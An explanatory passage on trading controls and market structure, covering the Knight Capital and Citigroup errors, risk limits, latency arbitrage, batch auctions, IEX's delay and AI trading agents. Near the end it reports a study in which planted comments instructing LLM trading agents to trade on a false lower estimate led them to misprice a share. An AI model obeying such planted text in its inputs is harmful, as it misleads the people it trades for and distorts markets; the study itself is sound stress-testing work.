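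In one attempted fix, the staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left all eight servers running Power Peg, although undoing the latest change is a sensible response to most software faults. If the router divided orders evenly, the share of flagged orders that set off the fault rose from one in eight to all of them.

### What each minute cost

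Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute and $170,000 a second. At that rate, a stop after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10.2 million, and a stop after five minutes to about $51 million.

These are averages, and the final loss also depended on the prices Knight later got for its positions. The early minutes probably cost less than the later ones, because the attempted fix had not yet spread the fault and a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the averages suggest.

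In the loss formula, Knight's time to notice was close to zero, at least for the positions themselves. Knight spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do about it, so a louder alarm at 9:30 would have changed little.

An automatic limit could have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but no program enforced it. By the end, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so at that rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000 at the limit.

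To enforce that limit, a program would also have needed to know which system to stop, but the account mixed positions from several systems. A check at the router would have been simpler, because it only had to compare the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered. Some strategies in one of Knight's other trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed a set loss. In a smaller accident in October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data for its quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send out wrong orders.

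### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a typing error on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked only one of the fields that displayed the order's value. The price feed for that field was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader.

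Citigroup's system had soft blocks, which traders could override, and hard blocks, which they could not. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how both handled the order. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft ones without reading the list. One warning concerned the order's total value, but showed only that the value could not be found. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

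The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. These stopped 58 of the individual stock orders, worth $248 billion. Orders worth another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. Once trading had started, automatic controls suspended a further $163 billion of orders. The remaining $24.6 billion of orders could still trade, over 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

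The execution program had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order, less than 14 minutes after trading began. The total was that low mainly because the program spread its sales over the whole day, in line with the usual trading volume. Traders choose such programs to get a better price, but this one also limited how fast the shares were sold. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss.

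The staff monitoring the trading did not stop it. In six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on a screen that another desk was covering for colleagues on leave. That desk did not pass them on. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A different team received only eight of the alerts because its system filtered out the rest. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

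The trader found the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked something correctly. Cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

The alerts at Knight came slowly enough to read and those at Citigroup came far too fast, but both depended on someone reading them, understanding them and acting in time. The hard blocks worked without anyone having to act. The soft blocks held the order until a person responded, but clicking through all 711 warnings took no more effort than clicking through one. Approval prompts for AI agents can also lead people to click through without reading.

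A hard block must still limit the right quantity. In London, the limit was $2 billion per stock, so an order of nearly $700 billion could have passed if it had been spread evenly across the 349 stocks. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on the value of the whole basket in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the actual order before any shares were sold.

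### What the rules require

Regulators had required automatic limits before both accidents. The US market access rule, adopted in 2010 and published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm.

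| | US market access rule | EU rules for algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| What a program checks before each order | Total credit or capital used by the customer and by the firm; price and size; signs of duplicate orders | Price, value and size; number of messages; number of times a strategy has repeated; the firm's own risk limits |
| Who sets the limits | The broker, even when the customer places the orders | The trading firm; a firm that lends clients its market access sets limits for them |
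| Who may let a blocked order through | Left to the broker's own procedures | A designated person, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it |
| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately |

The check on total capital is the one that limits a runaway program. If a broker has used $97 million of a $100 million limit, the check allows an order for $2 million but blocks one for $5 million. The total has to include orders still waiting to trade, because a fast program can send thousands before the first results come back. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they didn't count these waiting orders.

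The US rule puts the limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot raise them. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. These requirements did not prevent Knight's losses. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 that referred to "processes" instead of stating that the controls complied, and the reviews behind it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

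The EU rules address Knight's fault more directly. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, adds a check that compares the running total of child orders with the parent order, which Knight's router lacked. It also recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Traders should not be able to override hard blocks or get around them by splitting a large order.

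A kill switch is for problems these checks miss. It cancels orders that have not yet traded, so the EU rules require firms to know which program, trader or client each order came from. It cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then, and it would also have needed to shut down the router to prevent new orders.

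A manual kill switch also leaves the decision to a person. The EU rules require real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000 before anyone began deciding whether to use the switch.

### How limits fail

Staff can switch off a limit that seems to be in the way. On 20 August 2013 Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders to US exchanges. The bank had automatic blocks that cut off outgoing orders when there were too many messages, but an employee lifted them because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the bank's policy on them. Cancelling and repricing trades reduced Goldman's possible loss from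 $500 million to about $38 million, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The EU requirement that a second person authorise each exception addresses this weakness if that person has time to look at the order.

A limit can also be too high to have any effect. Finextra's *Merrill Lynch pays $12.5m fine over mini-flash crashes* reports that Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to five million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could be about 63 times the stock's daily volume. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) attributes at least 15 market disruptions in less than two years to such limits.

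Sensible limits can become too loose over time. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised this limit to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident two years later. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends making sure that temporarily changed limits return to their earlier values.

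No setting is perfectly safe, since a tight limit blocks legitimate trades and each false stop gives staff another reason to loosen it. Citigroup's London desk now has the $4 billion basket limit too, but that is 69 times the order the trader meant to place and nearly three times what was actually sold in 2022. The bank therefore also cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added a hard block based on each stock's usual trading volume.

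These limits apply regardless of why a program places an order, so they are useful for programs that nobody fully understands. ESMA notes that some firms now use AI to produce trading signals that conventional programs act on, often without human intervention. It expects firms, when they set their limits, to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce.

A firm's own limits cannot catch many firms doing the same thing. If 200 firms each have a limit of $50 million and all sell the same stock, they can sell $10 billion without triggering any block. Firm-level stops can also make the problem worse, as they did in the flash crash, when many took effect at once.

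## Trading races in microseconds and auctions at fixed intervals

Order limits, like trading halts, do little about a price swing that lasts less than a second. A 1 per cent fall lasting 25 milliseconds does not reach the US price bands, and every firm that contributed to it may have stayed well within its own limits.

### Swings too short for anyone to answer

Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for swings in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and moved by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day. Crashes and upward spikes were about equally frequent, and swings lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were roughly ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

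On a $50 share, 0.8 per cent is 40 cents. An investor whose stop order is triggered during the swing sells near the bottom. Because of the reaction gap, even an investor watching the screen could not have cancelled the order in time.

The sizes of swings that lasted more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size makes a swing rarer by the same factor. Share prices show the same pattern over minutes and days. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They infer that people still influence prices during longer swings, but that programs alone set prices during shorter ones. They suggest that people respond sooner to crashes than to spikes because most traders own shares and fear a fall.

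That is plausible, but the data contained prices without the traders' identities. The 650-millisecond chess figure seems to support it, but the evidence for that figure is weak.

To explain why fast trading would produce more violent swings, Johnson and colleagues use a simple model. N traders, human or machine, all watch the last m price moves, recorded only as up or down. Each trader has a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best lately. There are 2^(m+1) strategies that really differ from one another, and everything depends on whether this number is larger or smaller than N. The typical size of a price fluctuation, σ, is roughly

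more strategies than traders: σ ≈ √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1))

fewer strategies than traders: σ ≈ N/√(3 × 2^(m+1)), or up to 1.4 times as much

When 1,000 traders look back over 13 moves, they have 16,384 strategies to choose from. Few of them do the same thing, so their orders mostly cancel out and σ is about 31. When they look back over only three moves, they share just 16 strategies, so large groups unintentionally buy or sell together and σ is between 144 and 204. Doubling the number of traders raises σ to 42 in the first case and doubles it in the second.

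Speed matters in this model because a program that must act within microseconds has no time to process a long history, so it has to be simple, and simple programs tend to resemble one another. Johnson and colleagues tested two remedies, but only in the model. Adding traders with randomly chosen strategies shrank the swings by a factor of up to 1.4, and adding traders who do the opposite of the popular strategies shrank them about tenfold.

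A later study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), points to a different cause. It applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines accounted for nearly half of the increase, with 444 swings on 28 January 2021 during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall must buy shares back as the price rises. Without those swings, the 2021 count would still be almost twice that of 2014, although the two samples have only 81 companies in common.

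Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause of the swings is thin liquidity. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before a swing began, and the biggest jumps came with small trading volumes. Most swings occurred shortly after the market's 9:30 opening or its 4 p.m. close, when traders place or withdraw many of their orders. Cancelled orders leave fewer standing offers near the current price, so the next order trades at a much worse price. On this account, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program cancels the orders.

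The evidence for thin liquidity is more direct than the evidence for crowding, because Henrichs and colleagues could see the gap widen. But both explanations can be true. If programs supply most of the standing orders and follow similar rules, they will tend to cancel at the same moment, which can make liquidity disappear. Separating the two explanations would require complete order records that identify the traders, which neither study had.

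If thin liquidity is the cause, the remedy is to get traders to leave more orders standing. They hold back partly because someone faster may trade against an order before they can update it.

### One stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose one offers 100 shares of a stock at $50.00 and bids $49.98. The price on another exchange then jumps to $50.05. The offer at $50.00 is now stale, and the market maker's program sends a message to cancel it. Rival programs detect the same jump and send orders to buy at $50.00. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival pays $5,000 for shares worth $5,005, and the market maker is $5 worse off than if it had cancelled in time.

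This is latency arbitrage. No firm in the race has private information, because they all saw the same price on the other exchange. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) attributes the problem to the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and handles messages one by one. Making everyone equally fast would not help. If six equally fast firms react to the jump, the market maker is trying to cancel its quote while the other five are trying to buy, so the market maker loses five times out of six.

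The market maker has to recover these losses from its other customers. In the example, it earns about one cent a share on an ordinary sale and loses five when a rival buys at an outdated price. It breaks even if one sale in six goes to such a rival. If more do, the market maker must widen its spread or offer fewer shares.

For years nobody could measure how common such races were, because ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These messages include failures, such as an order for a quote that had just gone or a cancellation that came too late, so a race can be identified as a cluster of successes and failures around the same quote.

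The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small irregularities in the exchange's computers meant it was processed first. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume, or 44 per cent if the definition includes competitors up to three milliseconds apart.

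An average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money within a second in a fifth of them. At 537 races a day, that comes to around £1,100 a day for one share. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that roughly $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated this from nine weeks of data on one exchange, so it is less reliable than the 537 and the 22 per cent.

### Who pays

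Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and also lost 87 per cent of them, so they were competing mostly with each other. They did about 80 per cent of the taking in races but supplied only 42 per cent of the quotes taken. The direct losers were therefore mainly other trading firms, whose programs were also very fast by human standards.

These firms pass the cost on to investors. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that races work like a tax of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) on all trading outside the races, compared with an average spread of just over three basis points. Without the races, trading would cost investors about 17 per cent less. At that rate of tax, a saver who buys £10,000 of shares pays an extra 53 pence, and a pension fund that trades £100 million pays an extra £5,300.

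People lose only a little at a time from this priority gap, as customers of the slower machines. They have also gained from the automation that made the races possible. Trading has become considerably cheaper since the 1990s, when people on trading floors still handled most of it, and Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change has been good for investors on the whole.

The money firms spend to win these races is harder to defend. They pay for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and sites next to the exchanges. Once they have all become faster by the same amount, they finish in much the same order as before, and they start spending again.

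### How a batch auction works

The remedy that Budish and colleagues propose is a synchronised decision cycle called a frequent batch auction. Their 2013 draft used an interval of one second as its example, and the version they published in 2015 used a tenth of a second. It works like this:

1. During the interval, traders send in orders, which the exchange keeps sealed. They can change or cancel them until the interval ends.
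2. The exchange then adds up how many shares buyers want at each price and how many sellers will part with at each price.
3. It finds the price at which the two meet, and every trade takes place at that one price. A buyer who was willing to pay more pays no more than anyone else.
4. If one side has too many orders at exactly that price, the orders that came in during the interval share what is available. Arriving early in the interval gives no priority.
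5. The exchange publishes the result, carries over the orders that did not trade, and starts the next interval.

An example from Taiwan's former system shows the second and third steps. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and another 50 at 9.99. Sellers offer 50 at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, leaving 30 for sale at that price.

The auction protects a market maker with a stale quote in two ways. If the price elsewhere jumps to $50.05 in the middle of an interval, the market maker has the rest of the interval to cancel, which is ample time for any program. If it fails to cancel, its rivals have to outbid one another for the shares, because being first gives them no advantage. One bids $50.01, another bids $50.03, and the price rises towards $50.05, so the market maker sells at close to the right price.

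The second protection works only when at least two rivals bid in the same auction. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) shows in a model that very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in time. That trader faces no competing bids and keeps the whole profit. Longer intervals bring in more competitors and narrow the spread.

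Auctions at fixed intervals are also expected to deepen markets. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that market makers who no longer risk losses on stale quotes would offer more shares, which would make very short crashes less likely. This fits well with the evidence that such crashes start when few orders are standing. Slower crashes may require longer intervals between auctions. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan reports that running the same sequence of orders through auctions one second apart changes little, whereas auctions one minute apart make crashes noticeably milder. The calculation assumes that traders would send the same orders under either system, which they surely would not.

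Auctions have drawbacks too. Traders do not know until the end of the interval whether they have bought anything, and they can't adjust their holdings before then. Dividing the available stock in proportion to order size also tempts traders to ask for more than they want.

### How much an advantage in speed is still worth

A batch auction reduces the advantage of speed but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose one trader is faster than another by a time δ, and auctions are held at intervals of T. If news arrives early in the interval, both traders can respond before the auction. The faster trader gains only when there is enough time left for them to respond but not for the slower one, which is a window of length δ. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the faster trader has an advantage on a fraction δ/T of it.

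If a market holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, a program that is 100 microseconds faster than its rival gains from its lead on 0.1 per cent of news items, whereas in today's continuous markets it gains on all of them. A typical London race is decided by 5 to 10 microseconds. With these auctions, a lead that small would help on at most 0.01 per cent of items, so few firms would build a microwave tower to get it.

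A person who is one second behind the machines gets far less of this protection. With an auction every five seconds, the machines can still respond to 20 per cent of the news in an earlier auction than the person can. With an auction every tenth of a second, they can do so for all of it.

| Time between auctions | Rival ahead by 100 microseconds | Rival ahead by 1 second | Rival ahead by 10 seconds |
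|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 0.002% | 20% | 100% |
| 25 seconds | 0.0004% | 4% | 40% |
| 1 minute | 0.0002% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 0.00002% | 0.17% | 1.7% |

One second is a generous assumption for a person. Someone who has to read a headline and work out what it means for a share price is more likely to be ten seconds behind. To reduce the machines' advantage over that person to 0.1 per cent, auctions would have to be almost three hours apart. An interval long enough to end the races between machines may therefore still be too short for people to compete with them, and three hours is too long for anyone who needs to trade immediately.

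The arithmetic also holds only if news arrives evenly over time. If a government always publishes its employment figures just before an auction, even a small speed advantage is worth a great deal. Most people who buy shares aren't trying to trade on news before others do. Somebody saving for retirement gets the same price in the auction as the fastest firm, and benefits from a narrower spread without having to react to anything.

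### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan had the only major stock exchange that held auctions at fixed intervals throughout the day. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval in four steps from 25 seconds to five. In *Call auction frequency and market quality*, Twu and Wang (2018) found that the shorter intervals improved the market overall, by several measures of efficiency, liquidity and stability.

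Small investors may have seen less of the benefit. *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume* (Tseng, 2024) studied the first cut, from 25 to 20 seconds in July 2013, and the last, from 10 to 5 seconds in December 2014. After the last cut, individuals' orders in large companies' shares were less likely to trade, and institutions' share of trading rose by about 1.56 percentage points. By the δ/T rule, that cut doubled the share of news on which someone one second behind is at a disadvantage, from 10 to 20 per cent. The finding is consistent with the rule but doesn't prove it, and Tseng also found that the overall risk of placing such orders fell.

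On 23 March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions at fixed intervals to continuous trading. This was a rare opportunity to compare the two systems, but the timing makes the comparison difficult. A sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks (Taipei Times, 2020). The exchange also introduced several new types of order on the same day, according to its *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). Before that, traders could only place orders with a price limit.

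Two studies of the switch reach opposite conclusions. The finance researchers Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko wrote *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021). Citadel Securities, which published *Market Lens* (2022), is one of the world's largest market makers and has an interest in keeping markets continuous.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | The 100 largest companies in Taiwan | All shares, and the 30 most traded separately |
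| Compared with | Similar shares in South Korea | The Hong Kong market |
| Periods | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | The full year before the switch and the full year after |
| Measure of trading cost | Difference between the price paid and the midpoint of the quotes | How much prices vary over two minutes, as a stand-in for the spread |
| Result for cost | Up 5.1% | Down, saving investors 550 million to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year |

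Both studies compared Taiwan with a neighbour to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. If costs rise by 8 per cent in Taiwan and by 3 per cent in the other market, the method attributes the extra 5 percentage points to the switch. This works only if the two markets would otherwise have moved together. Indriawan and colleagues paired each Taiwanese share with a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility, and chose Korea partly because it had responded similarly to the virus. They left February, March and April, the worst months of the panic, out of their main comparison, but the results held when they included those months.

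They split the cost of trading into two parts. The first is the loss that market makers suffer when the price moves against them within 15 seconds of a trade, which should reflect latency arbitrage. It rose by 36 per cent, close to the 31 per cent of such losses that Aquilina and colleagues attribute to races in London. The second part, which covers the market makers' remaining costs and their profits, fell by 11 per cent, perhaps because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment. The two effects cancelled out in rarely traded shares, but the first was larger in the busiest ones, so trading those became more expensive.

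Citadel Securities found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Indriawan and colleagues counted only shares at the best price and found that the number fell by about 3 per cent, a barely significant change. Both findings could be right if traders moved their offers slightly further from the market price. Investors who need many shares would then be better off, and those who need few would be slightly worse off.

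Some of Citadel Securities' other figures are weaker. Its stand-in for the spread falls whenever prices are calm, whatever the reason. Its "before" year includes the crash of early March 2020, and comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong removes only the part of the crash's effect that both markets shared. The company also subtracts percentages where it should divide. Trading grew by 95 per cent in Taiwan and by 80 per cent in Hong Kong, which it reports as an extra 15 per cent for Taiwan. But 1.95 divided by 1.80 is 1.08, an extra 8 per cent, not far from the 5.8 per cent that Indriawan and colleagues found. The same correction reduces its 18 per cent fall in volatility to 16 per cent.

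Indriawan and colleagues have the better evidence, since they measured costs directly and compared similar shares. A weakness of their study is that it adjusts for trading volume and volatility, which the switch seems to have changed. Neither study can separate the effects of continuous trading from those of the new order types, and May to July 2020 was also an unusual period.

The amounts in dispute are small. An increase of 5.1 per cent adds about 11 Taiwan dollars to the cost of buying and reselling 100,000 dollars' worth of shares, compared with a tax of 300 dollars on the sale. Citadel Securities' estimated saving is one or two dollars on the same transaction.

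The switch doesn't show whether auctions every tenth of a second would work. With five seconds between auctions, market makers had to hold unwanted shares for a long time, which probably raised their costs. A much shorter interval might avoid much of that cost while keeping most of the protection against stale quotes, but nobody has tried it across an entire market.

Exchanges have little reason to try batch auctions, because they earn fees on trading volume and races add to volume. When the US exchange operator Cboe obtained permission for batch auctions in 2021, it planned to run them beside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Such a trial is less informative than Taiwan's switch, because traders can choose a system for each order, and a change in costs may only reflect which traders chose which system.

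### A delay of 350 microseconds

Investors Exchange (IEX), a US stock exchange, has taken a different approach since 2016, sending every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre that delays it by 350 microseconds. The coil is an unusual speed governor because its purpose is to give something else time to act first.

A delay that is the same for everybody does not change who wins. If two orders enter the coil five microseconds apart, they leave it five microseconds apart. The protection comes from IEX's software, which monitors prices on other exchanges using data that does not pass through the coil. When the software detects that a price is about to change, it moves or cancels the standing quotes it protects.

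Suppose the price jumps on another exchange, and the news takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX. A fast trader's order may arrive at the coil at about the same time, but it needs another 350 microseconds to get through. By then the software has updated the quote. According to Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. A 350-microsecond delay therefore gives the software a useful lead.

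The best evidence that IEX is addressing a real problem is the timing of its trades. Its software predicts that a price is about to change during only 0.007 per cent of the day, or roughly 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour session. Yet 24 per cent of IEX's trading happens then, over 3,000 times as much as if trades were spread evenly. Ordinary investors trade more when prices move, but not nearly that much more, and they cannot aim at a window of microseconds. This shows that fast traders seek out stale quotes, but not how much money the delay saves investors.

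In September 2025 the SEC allowed IEX to use the same method for options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Stale quotes are a bigger worry with options than with shares. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, and when one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes. One firm told the regulator it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce losses from stale quotes and still could not eliminate them. Another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

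Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 per cent of US share options trading, challenged the rule in court. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", as Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reports. The company also said that the SEC had no trading data showing that latency arbitrage existed in options. It objected to measuring the effect by the share of the day in which quotes might change, because ordinary investors may also trade most at those moments.

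The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. On the last point, Rosenbaum found the company's suggestion conceivable but noted that the company had offered no evidence for it. The decision clears the way for the new exchange to open later in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). The ruling is a limited endorsement because the court decided only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, which is a very lenient test. The SEC relied largely on comments from firms and on its own experience with shares, and no trading data for the new exchange could exist before it opened.

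The charge of favouritism has some substance. IEX's design works like an asymmetric delay, which holds up orders that would take a quote but lets updates to the quote through at once. Exchanges in Chicago and London have proposed delays of their own, and Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have not reached a consensus on them. Unlike a batch auction, which makes the order of arrival within an interval irrelevant for both sides, an asymmetric delay keeps the race and gives market makers a head start. They provide quotes for everybody else, which is a good reason to favour them. But if the head start is too long, they can show attractive prices and withdraw them whenever somebody tries to trade, so an investor who sees 10,000 shares on offer may get none.

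A head start of 350 microseconds is enough for a market maker that updates its own quotes if it is no more than 350 microseconds slower than its rivals. That is plenty in races decided by five or ten microseconds, but a person who is one second behind would need a head start almost 3,000 times as long. IEX's software avoids this problem by changing the quotes itself, so their owner does not have to be fast. In options, however, only market makers can sign up for this protection.

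Deliberate delays might also disturb the wider market. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) examines half a second of trading in the shares of Suncor, an energy company. Three times, a bunch of late price reports reached the market together, and each time the price moved abruptly a few milliseconds later. Johnson's explanation is that programs relying on the slower reports treated each bunch as a sudden burst of trading and quickly began trading too. This is a single example, and those delays were accidental and less regular than the ones a coil produces. But IEX handles only about 3 per cent of US share trading, so its record is weak evidence that the market would stay stable if every exchange added a delay of its own choosing.

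## AI agents that trade, shop and move bank deposits

If an AI agent needed three seconds to read a headline and choose what to do, faster traders would always beat it to an outdated price. So far, few such agents trade on their own. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, according to the Bank of England speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

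Shopping is at a similar stage. Agents mostly recommend products and a person still makes the purchase, though Breeden notes that technology and payment firms are working to automate that last step. Researchers therefore have to use experiments and simulations to study what would happen if agents took over trades, purchases and transfers on a large scale.

### Slower than trading code, but more alike

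A conventional trading program applies fixed rules to a few numbers. An agent built on a language model can read a central bank's statement, compare savings accounts and fill in a transfer form. It takes seconds to make each decision, not much less than an attentive person would. But the same model can do this for a million customers at once, even overnight, and check again an hour later.

The speed gap therefore comes mainly from the number of decisions that agents can make at the same time. Agents acting for a million savers could find better accounts and move the money in an afternoon. Even if each saver needed only half an hour to do this themselves, they would act at different times over several months, and many would never start.

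They might also all choose the same account, because they run on only a few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of automated wealth management, cites figures that put one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5 per cent in September 2026. Three providers received 88 per cent of what companies paid to build on such models. Barr is concerned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets.

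### Copying others and thinking alike

Economists use "herding" to describe both traders copying one another and traders separately reaching the same decision because they reason alike. Experiments suggest that AI agents copy one another less than people do, but often reach the same decision separately.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment with four language models, using near-identical instructions. In the original experiment, 32 financial professionals traded an asset whose value was either high or low. Each trader received a private signal, a colour that hinted at the value, and could also see what others had done. Economists call it an information cascade when traders ignore their private signals and follow other people's trades.

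| | Professionals | AI agents | 
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private signal | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the agents did ignore their signal, they traded against the crowd. They did this too much, because other people's trades can carry information and following them is sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee therefore gave some agents extra guidance on how to make the most profit, much as a bank might tune a model before using it. This brought back some herding, as the guided agents joined cascades when it was profitable, but they remained reluctant. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that they left most of the profitable opportunities unused and joined more of the unprofitable cascades than the unguided agents had.

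Another variation may show the second kind of herding. The models behaved much as before when green stood for a probable high value and red for a low one, but they made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. The swap might confuse a person too, but a quirk in a model affects every agent that runs on it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike the models are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price, trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then checked whether what remained rose and fell together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

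The remainders of two models agreed more when the models were more capable. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. But if the pattern holds, buying models from several suppliers gives less protection than one would hope.

Ross and colleagues describe the consequence with a standard formula. If N agents each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

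(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010, so ρ was roughly 0.48. A hundred agents as alike as those in the experiment would reduce the variance only to 0.010, about the same as two independent agents would, whereas a hundred independent agents would reduce it to 0.0002.

Agreement among agents need not destabilise a market, and it can be useful when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues also simulated trading in one share whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents saw a noisy estimate of that value. As agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely.

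In a further test, every agent received eight comments each round, all saying that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Suppose the share is worth $120 and trades at $100. An agent that believes the comments values the share at $96 or less, and sells when it should buy. In a market made up only of AI agents, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Only 42 per cent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

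The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would follow planted instructions. A careful firm would try to filter such text out. Still, the agents could do this damage without a speed advantage, as long as they used the same estimate at the same time.

### When many agents sell by the same rule

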